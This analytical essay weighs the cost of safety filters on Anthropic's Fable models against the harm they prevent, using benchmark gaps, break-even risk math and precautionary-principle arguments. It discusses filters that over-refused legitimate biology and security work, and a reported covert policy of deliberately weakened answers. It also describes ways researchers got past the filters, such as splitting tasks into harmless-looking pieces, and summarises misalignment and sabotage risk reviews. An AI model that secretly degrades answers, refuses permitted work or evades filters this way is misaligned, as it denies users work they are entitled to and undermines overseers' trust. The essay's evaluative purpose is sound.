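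Another testing company, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 in two ways:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the graduate-level science questions, Fable drops from second place to 94th. The difference between the two scores implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable refused them. The overall index hardly changes, so a reader who saw only the index would not know that Fable refused more than a third of them.

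The first column applies to someone who uses Anthropic's apps, and the second to a programmer who hasn't turned fallback on. Neither column measures how much the filters reduce performance. That would require Mythos 5's answers to the refused questions, and the outside testers had no access to that model.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over at some point. Some of this difference may exist because the flagged tasks were harder. The testers also had trouble telling which model had done the work, because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer.

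### A hidden restriction and a suspension

Anthropic first handled requests about frontier AI development differently from the others, by having Fable give deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. The company disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Ball said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

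The day after launch, Anthropic apologized, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests about AI development now go to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert had accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's aims.

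The 0.03% figure greatly understates how much a hidden restriction harms users. Suppose an AI researcher receives 100 poor answers, one of which Anthropic weakened on purpose. The researcher can't tell which one, and may have to check all 100 with another model. Outsiders can't count hidden interventions, so they can't test the company's estimate. A drawback of visible fallback is that people trying to get past a filter can see when they have failed.

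On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

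This suspension restricted use much more than the filters did. If usage is steady, 19 days without Fable affect as many sessions as filters that trigger in 5% of sessions would affect in 380 days. In both cases, people could still use Opus 4.8.

Anthropic argues that the suspension prevented little harm. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. The company also says that the government's AI testing center examined the filters and agreed that they were extremely strong, which would support the case for lifting the controls.

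Fable returned with a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The security news site CyberScoop expected defensive work to become even harder. By Anthropic's account, the method had reached only into the safety margin and gave attackers nothing that weaker models couldn't provide. If so, the filter's main benefit was to end the suspension, and it made Fable less useful to programmers.

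### Looser filters in August and September

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, which probably explains why it refused nearly every case in the rare-disease diagnosis test mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad filter by arguing that dangerous and useful biology can look alike. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

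On 7 August, Anthropic reported that a new filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

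The 85% reduction is measured against an earlier filter that blocked nearly everything, so it does not by itself show that the new filter is very precise. In September, Anthropic made a narrower claim, applying the same percentage to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both claims can be true only if such questions made up most of the earlier fallbacks.

In its August announcement, the company also says it launched with such a wide margin because waiting for better filters would have delayed Fable by "weeks or months" for everyone. The new biology filter arrived about two months after launch. Until then, people who asked about biology went without Fable's answers, while others could use it except during the suspension. People whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 were no worse off than before the launch, because they already had that model. The early launch therefore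 looks clearly better for users than waiting, provided that the broad filters stopped misuse as well as the later ones.

The critics instead compared the launch with one that had more accurate filters. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable had passed his routine incident response and forensics work to the older model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the filters as overeager and not very precise.

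Anthropic largely concedes this. The remaining dispute is whether it could have had better filters ready by June. The August improvement shows that a more accurate biology filter was possible, but not that the company could have built it two months sooner. Records of real requests may have helped Anthropic improve the filter, since it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly to find and reduce false positives.

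Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's filters often blocked. If, for example, 40 of every 100 earlier interventions were on this kind of work, allowing it would remove those 40 even if the filter became no better at recognizing harm, and greater accuracy would account for only the other 20. The earlier filters also included the strict one added in July, so some of the improvement may come from undoing that change.

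Some evidence suggests that the looser filters didn't weaken protection. In Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to produce known exploits, and never obtained a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers succeeded by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model do the critical steps.

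Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the new model is better at cyberattacks. Safeguards can therefore reduce a model's usefulness more as models become more capable, even while the filters improve.

### Comparing the two versions

Anthropic's paired scores are the most direct measure of how much the restrictions reduce performance. None of these tests includes an attacker, so the gap between the paired scores is the performance lost in the nominal case.

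| Test | Version | Fable | Mythos | Gap in points | Gap as a share of Mythos's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 95.0% | 95.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 5 | 80.0% | 80.3% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% | 3.7 | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder technical tasks) | 5 | 42% | 45% | 3 | 7% |
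| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 5.2 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 | 0.9% |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and engineering design. Fable 5.1 attempted each task 15 times and Mythos 5.1 attempted each 10 times. When Fable's filters intervened, Opus 4.8 finished the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finished the biology tasks. Mythos succeeded in 60.9% of its attempts and Fable in 55.8%, so the filters reduced the success rate by 5.1 points, or 8% of the rate without them.

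The comparison isolates the effect of the restrictions unusually well, because the model, the programming tool and the effort setting were the same. But it is not very precise, with Anthropic giving standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for the scores. If the two errors are independent, the 95% range for the gap runs from almost zero to about 10 points. The other two Terminal-Bench comparisons show smaller gaps in the same direction, so the whole difference is unlikely to be chance.

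The 8% gap looks larger when the new model is compared with Opus 5, which has looser filters and scored 52.3% on the same test. The new model beat Opus 5 by 8.6 points without filters, but by only 3.5 points with them. The filters therefore removed about 60% of the improvement that a customer would otherwise get by choosing Fable 5.1 over Opus 5. On SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, the filters removed only about 3% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8.

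The June system card gives the fallback rate for only one test in the table, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable's attempts. If the filters caused the whole 3.7-point gap between Mythos and Fable, they reduced the success rate in those attempts by about 18 points. That is much more than the 5.3 points by which Opus 4.8, at 82.7%, trailed Mythos on the full test. The flagged tasks may have been the ones on which Mythos had the greatest advantage, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower the success rate. With 445 attempts per model, chance could also explain much of the gap.

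The latest pair, for version 5.2, shows almost no loss, with a gap of 0.7 points. But the standard errors for earlier models on that test were 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the true gap could be zero or several points. The result also doesn't show whether the loss on Terminal-Bench 4.0 has fallen, because the tasks are different.

These tests mostly consist of work that the filters are supposed to allow. Anthropic's page on Fable 5.2 gives only the scores of the unrestricted version, Mythos 5.2, for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. In one of these, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of known software flaws. In June, with fallback turned off, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's cyberattack tests. The gap between the two versions therefore ranges from nearly nothing to the model's entire ability, depending on the test, and the tests with published scores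 for both versions are ones where the gap is small.

### Access for vetted professionals

Anthropic can give selected users more access, which reduces the loss for blocked professions without loosening the filters for everyone. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and operators of critical software. According to CSO, by early June the company was expanding access to an earlier Mythos model to 150 organizations.

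Security teams can now apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists and drug developers can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Each program relaxes the filters only in its own field. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organizations, and the life-sciences program had just enrolled its first participants. By November, security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

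How much these programs help depends on how many legitimate users they reach. If 10,000 professionals need blocked capabilities and a program admits 500, the other 9,500 must still use the older model. Independent researchers, students and people outside the United States may find it hardest to qualify. The announcements of versions 5.1 and 5.2 give no acceptance rates or waiting times. Admitting more people would increase the chance that someone misuses or steals an approved account.

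OpenAI also has a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, Anthropic's page lists 61% for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but each company used its own tasks. There is no score on that test for OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, so the figures don't measure what OpenAI's restrictions take away from ordinary users.

### What the 8% leaves out

An average over 66 tasks doesn't show which users are affected. A gap of 5.1 points is equivalent to failing between three and four of the tasks every time. Blocked work in computational biology could account for the whole gap, in which case a biologist might lose most of the benefit of the new model while a physicist would lose nothing.

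The test also requires the model to attempt every task, whereas real users can give up. A laboratory that expects constant fallbacks may never start a project that needs Mythos, so the filters will have no intervention to record. Others may move to a competitor. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account, but such departures would distort the trigger rate. Suppose the filters trigger in 50 of 1,000 sessions, and the users behind 30 of those 50 sessions leave. The rate falls from 5% to about 2%, although the filters have not changed and the company has lost the customers they affected most.

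Comparing Fable's scores with Mythos's also can't show how much harm the filters prevent. Anthropic's tests do show what the filters withhold. Without them, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, with its usual outer layers of protection switched off. But a break-even calculation would also need estimates of how many people would try to use the model for attacks, how often they would succeed, and how much more damage they would do than with the tools they already have.

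## From a measured cost to a level of restriction

Nobody has good estimates of most of those quantities. A company can still turn the question around and ask how much harm a safeguard would have to prevent to be worth what it costs. The argument for setting restrictions this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company can measure what a safeguard costs.
2. Someone can estimate how much harm it prevents.
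3. The cost and the harm are comparable.
4. Restriction should therefore stop where one more step would cost more than it prevents.

### The break-even calculation

The *break-even risk reduction* is the smallest fall in the probability of harm that would justify a safeguard's cost:

break-even risk reduction = yearly cost of the safeguard / loss if the disaster happens.

Suppose people use a model for one billion sessions a year, a filter interrupts 5% of them, and each interruption costs the user 50 cents in lost time or a worse answer. The figures in this example are invented, although 5% was also the upper limit Anthropic reported for Fable 5 at launch. The yearly cost is 1 billion × 0.05 × $0.50 = $25 million. If the filter is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, then to break even it has to cut the yearly probability of that disaster by 25 million / 100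 billion = 0.00025, or 0.025 percentage points. That means preventing one such disaster every 4,000 years on average.

The answer moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Break-even reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | 0.025 |
| 85% fewer interruptions | $3.75 million | 0.00375 |
| Fallback cuts each loss to 5 cents | $2.5 million | 0.0025 |
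| Each interruption ruins $20 of an agent's work | $1 billion | 1 |
| The disaster does $1 trillion of damage | $25 million | 0.0025 |

What an interruption costs matters as much as how many there are, and a trigger rate covers only the second.

The filter may also prevent smaller harms. If it stops 1,000 ordinary cyberattacks a year that would each do $20,000 of damage, that offsets $20 million of its cost. Reducing the risk of disaster then has to be worth only the remaining $5 million, so the break-even reduction falls to 0.005 points.

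### Judging the last step

A filter can pass this test easily and still be too broad. Suppose the company can choose between a narrow filter and a broad one with a large safety margin, again with invented probabilities:

| Filter | Sessions interrupted | Yearly cost | Yearly probability of disaster | Expected damage | Cost plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | 0.200% | $200 million | $200 million |
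| Narrow | 0.75% | $3.75 million | 0.050% | $50 million | $53.75 million |
| Broad | 5% | $25 million | 0.045% | $45 million | $70 million |

Compared with no filter, the broad filter cuts the probability of disaster by 0.155 percentage points, six times what it needs to break even, but the narrow filter achieves nearly all of that reduction. Moving from narrow to broad adds $21.25 million in cost and prevents only $5 million of expected damage. The added cost would be worthwhile only if the disaster would do more than $425 billion of damage. Likewise, in the knapsack example, each further increase in Γ made sense only for a larger possible loss.

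A company can use the same figures to decide whether to loosen a filter. Switching from the broad filter to the narrow one removes 85% of the interruptions and saves $21.25 million, which is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly probability of disaster by more than 0.02125 points. If the company announces only that interruptions have fallen by 85%, readers can't judge whether the change was worthwhile, because they don't know how much the risk rose.

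### The price hidden in a risk limit

Many people dislike putting a price on a disaster and would rather set a limit on its probability. In optimization, such a limit has a *shadow price*, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly.

Suppose that interrupting each additional 1% of sessions costs $5 million and halves the probability of disaster. If the company interrupts *r* percent of sessions, then

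cost *C*(*r*) = $5 million × *r* and probability *p*(*r*) = 0.2% × (1/2)^*r*.

A limit of 0.025% requires three halvings, so the company interrupts 3% of sessions at a cost of $15 million. The same choice of *r* also minimizes

*C*(*r*) + λ*p*(*r*),

provided that λ, the shadow price, has the right value. A company that puts the damage from a disaster at *L* would minimize *C*(*r*) + *Lp*(*r*). The two expressions are identical when λ = *L*, so the limit has the same effect as a particular valuation of the disaster. Here λ is about $29 billion. Halving the limit to 0.0125% costs another $5 million and doubles λ to about $58 billion. For a $100 billion disaster, the best limit is about 0.007%, which means interrupting 4.8% of sessions.

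So a developer that refuses to put a value on a disaster still sets one implicitly, unless it blocks everything. Shadow prices can also expose inconsistencies even when people disagree about the right value. Suppose a company's cybersecurity filter has a shadow price of $20 billion and its biology filter one of $200 billion, and the two disasters would be equally bad. Loosening the biology filter a little and spending the savings on a stricter cybersecurity filter would then lower the total risk at no extra cost. Making this comparison requires knowing how each filter changes the probabilities.

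### Benefits that nobody records

The first premise, which looks the safest, relies on losses that companies can measure by counting interruptions and comparing a model's scores with and without filters. These figures omit work that people never attempt and the discoveries that would have come from it. If the unrecorded losses are nine times as large as the recorded ones, the break-even reduction in the main example rises from 0.025 to 0.25 points.

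Experiments could reveal some of what is missing. If more qualified biologists apply for unrestricted access than a company will admit, it could choose among them by lottery and compare what the winners and losers accomplish over the following year. The comparison would capture projects the losers abandoned as well as requests the filter blocked. It would miss the benefit to patients of a drug that arrives ten years later, so the measured cost would still be too low. A safeguard that fails the test even with an understated cost is therefore probably too strict, and one that passes narrowly may be too.

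### How well anyone can estimate the harm prevented

The second premise is much weaker. For misuse, a rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

fall in yearly probability = serious attempts per year × share the safeguard stops × chance that a stopped attempt would have succeeded × share of attackers with no other way to succeed.

If attackers make 200 attempts, the filter stops 90% of them, each would otherwise have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and half of the attackers have no alternative, the result is 0.09 percentage points, well above the break-even of 0.025. If the chance of success is 1 in a million, the result falls to 0.009 points and the filter no longer breaks even. Testers can estimate the share of attempts stopped, and a company can at least count the attempts it detects. Nobody can observe how often a stopped attempt would have led to a disaster.

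Developers mostly describe such risks in words. In its headings, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes expected harm as "low" for some kinds of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and describes other harms as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "low" means a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, a $25 million safeguard has to remove at least a quarter of the risk of a $100 billion disaster to justify its cost. At 1 in 100,000, even removing all of the risk wouldn't justify it.

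METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged that Anthropic's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

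This matters for the calculation because a low level of risk doesn't show that safeguards reduced the risk by much. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, its safeguards may be preventing very little now, though that could change with the next model. The review doesn't establish how much they prevent. It was relatively lightweight by its own description, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and dealt with misalignment, whereas Fable's filters target misuse by people.

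METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern:

- In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, the reviewers found inadequate support for the conclusion that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.
- METR (2026) also reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak, and relied partly on the weeks in which people had already used the model without a major incident.
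- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A few weeks without an accident is some evidence against frequent accidents, but almost none about rare ones. If the absence of disasters were the only evidence, it would take about 12,000 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 1 in 4,000.

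Defenders of the calculation can reply that it doesn't need an exact estimate. A safeguard is worthwhile if every reasonable estimate of the risk reduction is above the break-even value, and not worthwhile if every one is below it. Safeguards that sacrifice little to protect against very large disasters can often be justified this way. A broad safety margin is harder to judge because it requires estimating how much blocking the last few requests reduces the risk. That reduction is a small difference between two poorly known probabilities, so it is even less certain than either of them.

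### Attackers who change their plans

Even a good estimate goes out of date when attackers adapt. Suppose a filter that costs $25 million a year reduces the probability of disaster by 0.15 percentage points in its first year, and attackers' new methods halve that reduction every year after. By the fourth year the reduction is 0.019 points, below the break-even. The calculation has to be repeated, with testers who know about the filter and have time to work around it.

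Attackers can also switch to another company's model. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a filter costs each of them $25 million a year. If all five install one, the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster falls by 0.2 percentage points, which prevents $200 million of expected damage at a total cost of $125 million. If only one does, attackers use the other four models and the filter prevents nothing. A company that applies the stopping rule on its own will therefore reject a filter that would be worthwhile if all five installed it.

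Some companies' policies allow this reasoning. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had included clauses for judging a safeguard partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's version at the time let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

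The example also shows a flaw in the stopping rule, which works when each step of restriction prevents less than the one before. With the five companies, the first four steps prevent nothing and the fifth prevents everything, so someone who stops at the first step that isn't worthwhile never reaches the worthwhile combination. Comparing whole packages of safeguards as well as single steps fixes this. When steps involve several companies, acting on the result requires an industry agreement or a regulator.

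### Who pays and who is protected

The third premise requires costs and losses to be measured in the same unit. American regulators routinely compare the two in dollars, and typically value each prevented death at roughly $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would account for the $100 billion loss in the example. If the loss is treated as infinite, the formula gives a break-even reduction of zero, and any cost seems justified.

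Measuring costs and harms in the same unit doesn't make the comparison fair, because they fall on different people. Losses of 50 cents each for 50 million users and $5,000 each for 5,000 researchers both total $25 million, but the researchers have a much stronger complaint. Most victims of a disaster might never have used the model. A company can reduce the unfairness by giving the researchers vetted access, but adjusting the total can't determine how much one group should give up to protect another.

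The company's own incentives differ from both. If it would have to pay only $2 billion of the $100 billion, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, a filter that costs it $25 million has to cut the probability by 1.25 percentage points to pay for itself. The company would therefore reject many safeguards that are worthwhile for society. Its costs differ too, because when a customer switches to an equally good competitor, the company loses revenue but the customer loses very little.

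Public statements tend to confuse a developer's losses from safeguards with its users' losses. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's strong biological safeguards among measures that were "very costly to us commercially". The reply is evidence that Anthropic accepts some losses for safety, but it doesn't show how much biologists lost.

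### Which figures developers publish

A developer can mislead by publishing only some of its measurements, even if all of them are accurate. Suppose filters lower a model's score by 3 points on each of ten tests, and every measured gap has a standard error of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about zero on average, so a company that reported only that test would seem to have safeguards that didn't lower scores. A company that opposes a new rule may instead be tempted to report only the largest gaps, since it benefits from a high estimate of what compliance would cost.

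Anthropic's reporting on a related subject, AI's effect on the speed of its research, shows how much wording can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public risk report said that AI was speeding up the research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version said a factor above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement would also have been true if the factor were 1.3.

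Outside evaluators are the usual answer to this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. This improves on the company choosing figures alone, but readers still have to take much on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed.

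### Safety frameworks and a proposed wait

Developers' current policies contain few of the numbers the calculation needs. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No company scored above 10% for quantitative thresholds on deployment safeguards, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed.

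None of the frameworks expressed acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage running into the hundreds of billions. That definition gives a loss for the break-even formula, but OpenAI did not state what probability of that loss it would accept. Some companies have since revised their policies, including Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced the version in the study.

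The study scores four areas of risk management (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk), and none of their definitions includes the burden safeguards place on users. Meta came closest to the subject when it said it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying both risks and benefits. Thresholds for safeguards would not be enough on their own, because a company can meet any limit on successful jailbreaks by blocking nearly everything. A second limit, on how many legitimate requests the safeguard may block, would prevent that.

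Waiting periods raise the same question on a larger scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because of AI's benefits in areas such as medicine and the fight against poverty. The essay's introduction describes these benefits but doesn't estimate what would be lost through a delay.

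A wait could lead to many deaths if Amodei is right about the benefits of AI. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Suppose those cures would save 10 million lives a year, and the wait delays all of them by its full length. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would then lead to between 1.6 and 2.5 million deaths. To prevent as many deaths in expectation, it would have to cut the probability of a disaster that kills a billion people by 0.16 to 0.25 percentage points. If laboratory work and clinical trials set the pace, and the wait delays cures by only a tenth of its length, the required reduction is also a tenth as large. On the other hand, a wait before every new generation of models could add up to most of a year after four generations.

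These deaths would be as hard to see as the ones in RAND's model of self-driving cars. They are also only one side of the comparison, because the wait is meant to give people time to find dangers before a model helps create a stronger one. Companies could begin by estimating the cost of delays that have already happened. Amodei has disclosed one in Anthropic's own training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

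### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders could do the calculation only if the developer published the following for each safeguard. If publishing a figure would help attackers, an independent evaluator could check it and publish a range instead.

1. The number of sessions and exchanges in a fixed period, and the share of each that the safeguard interrupted, by field and by whether the user got a refusal or a fallback answer.
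2. The share of interruptions that hit legitimate requests, from a random sample that outsiders have checked, with blocks in the safety margin listed separately.
3. The success rates of the restricted model, the unrestricted model and the fallback model on the interrupted tasks, with margins of error and an estimate of the time users lost.
4. The number of people who applied for vetted access, how many the company admitted, how long they waited, and what those it turned away did instead.
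5. The rates of blocked legitimate requests and missed harmful ones at the current threshold and at one stricter and one looser setting. Without these, nobody can judge the last step.
6. The success rate of skilled attackers with and without the safeguard, how many hours they had to adapt, and how well they did with other available tools.
7. The share of traffic on which the safeguard was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of this kind that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A filter that stops 90% of harmful requests but covers only 80% of them stops 72%.
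8. A numerical range for the yearly probability of each serious harm, with and without the safeguard, along with the reasoning behind it and the assumed size of the loss.
9. The highest probability of each harm that the company is willing to accept, and who would bear the loss if it happened.
10. The definitions behind all of these figures, fixed before the results are known, and a record of every later change.

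## Caution when the loss could be irreversible

The break-even calculation divides a safeguard's cost by the loss it should prevent, so that loss must be finite. Some writers on risk deny that the loss from human extinction, or from any other irreversible collapse, is finite. If they are right, a measured cost such as the 8% gap between Fable and Mythos should not count against a safeguard meant to prevent such a loss.

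### Ruin and ordinary harm

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that if an action might cause *ruin*, meaning permanent harm that spreads through a whole system, the people proposing it should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this strict rule only to ruin, and accept cost-benefit analysis when harm is local and a society can recover from it.

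Part of their case is that small yearly risks of ruin accumulate, just as small chances of a blocked exchange do over a long task. An independent risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Someone who considered each year separately might accept the 0.1% every time. A developer that accepted a 0.1% risk with each of 20 new models would take on a total risk of about 2%.

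Ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. If that risk starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, the total risk never exceeds about 1.5%. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that people should treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. Because risk accumulates, there is good reason to keep reducing it and to limit how often anyone takes it, but accumulation alone doesn't show that a single exposure is unacceptable.

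They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever. Any chance of ruin would then outweigh every finite benefit. But if other dangers have a combined 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, its expected future is about 1,000 years, so the loss would be enormous but finite. Treating the loss as infinite also makes a 0.1% chance of ruin as bad as a 10% chance, so it can't help anyone choose between two options that both carry some risk of ruin.

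### When every option carries a risk

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) makes a similar objection to precaution in general. In its strongest form, the precautionary principle requires regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. Sunstein calls this form "literally paralyzing" because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, all of which create risks. For example, both running Japan's nuclear reactors and shutting them down put lives at risk.

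Weaker versions avoid this problem. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, applies to serious or irreversible damage. It says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures", so the cost of a safeguard matters.

Taleb and colleagues avoid most of the paralysis by limiting their rule to ruin. Expensive electricity isn't ruin, and they consider even the harm from nuclear accidents comparatively limited. The paralysis returns when caution could also lead to ruin. Suppose releasing an AI model would add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of extinction, but vaccines developed with its help would reduce the probability that a pandemic causes extinction from 0.4% to 0.2%. A rule against every risk of ruin forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. Minimizing the total probability of ruin favors release, which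 brings the total to 0.3% instead of 0.4%, but this requires estimating small probabilities, which strict precaution was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Under it, regulators lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but they must still consider what their precautions cost, look for the cheapest effective ones, and count the new risks those precautions create.

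### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues assume that ruin is infinitely bad. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result from assumptions that economists routinely use. He calls this result the *dismal theorem*.

Economists use *utility* to describe how well off people are at each level of consumption. An extra dollar adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, and a number η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much with η = 1 and a quarter as much with η = 2. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. With η = 2, a drop to a fraction *c* of today's consumption lowers utility by 1/*c* − 1, in suitable units.

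The table compares two sets of invented probabilities. In both, the chance of keeping only 10% of today's consumption is 1%. Each later row describes a disaster that leaves a tenth as much consumption as the row above. The last two columns show the disaster's probability multiplied by the loss of utility.

| Consumption left | Loss of utility | Expected loss if each row is a hundredth as likely as the last | Expected loss if each row is a tenth as likely as the last |
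|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0099 | 0.0990 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.1000 |
| Total if the rows continue forever | | About 0.101 | No limit |

When probabilities fall a hundredfold per row, the worst disasters add little to the total. When they fall only tenfold, each row adds about as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. How fast probabilities must fall to keep the total finite depends on η. With η = 3, the loss of utility grows about a hundredfold per row, so even a hundredfold fall in probability isn't enough.

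Statisticians call a distribution *fat-tailed* if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly. Weitzman expects fat tails wherever people have to learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and researchers know its average. If they also know its standard deviation, the chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance is about 1 in 3,700. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's. Weitzman applies this to the logarithm of consumption, so each further tenfold fall in consumption eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, a slower decline than in the table's last column.

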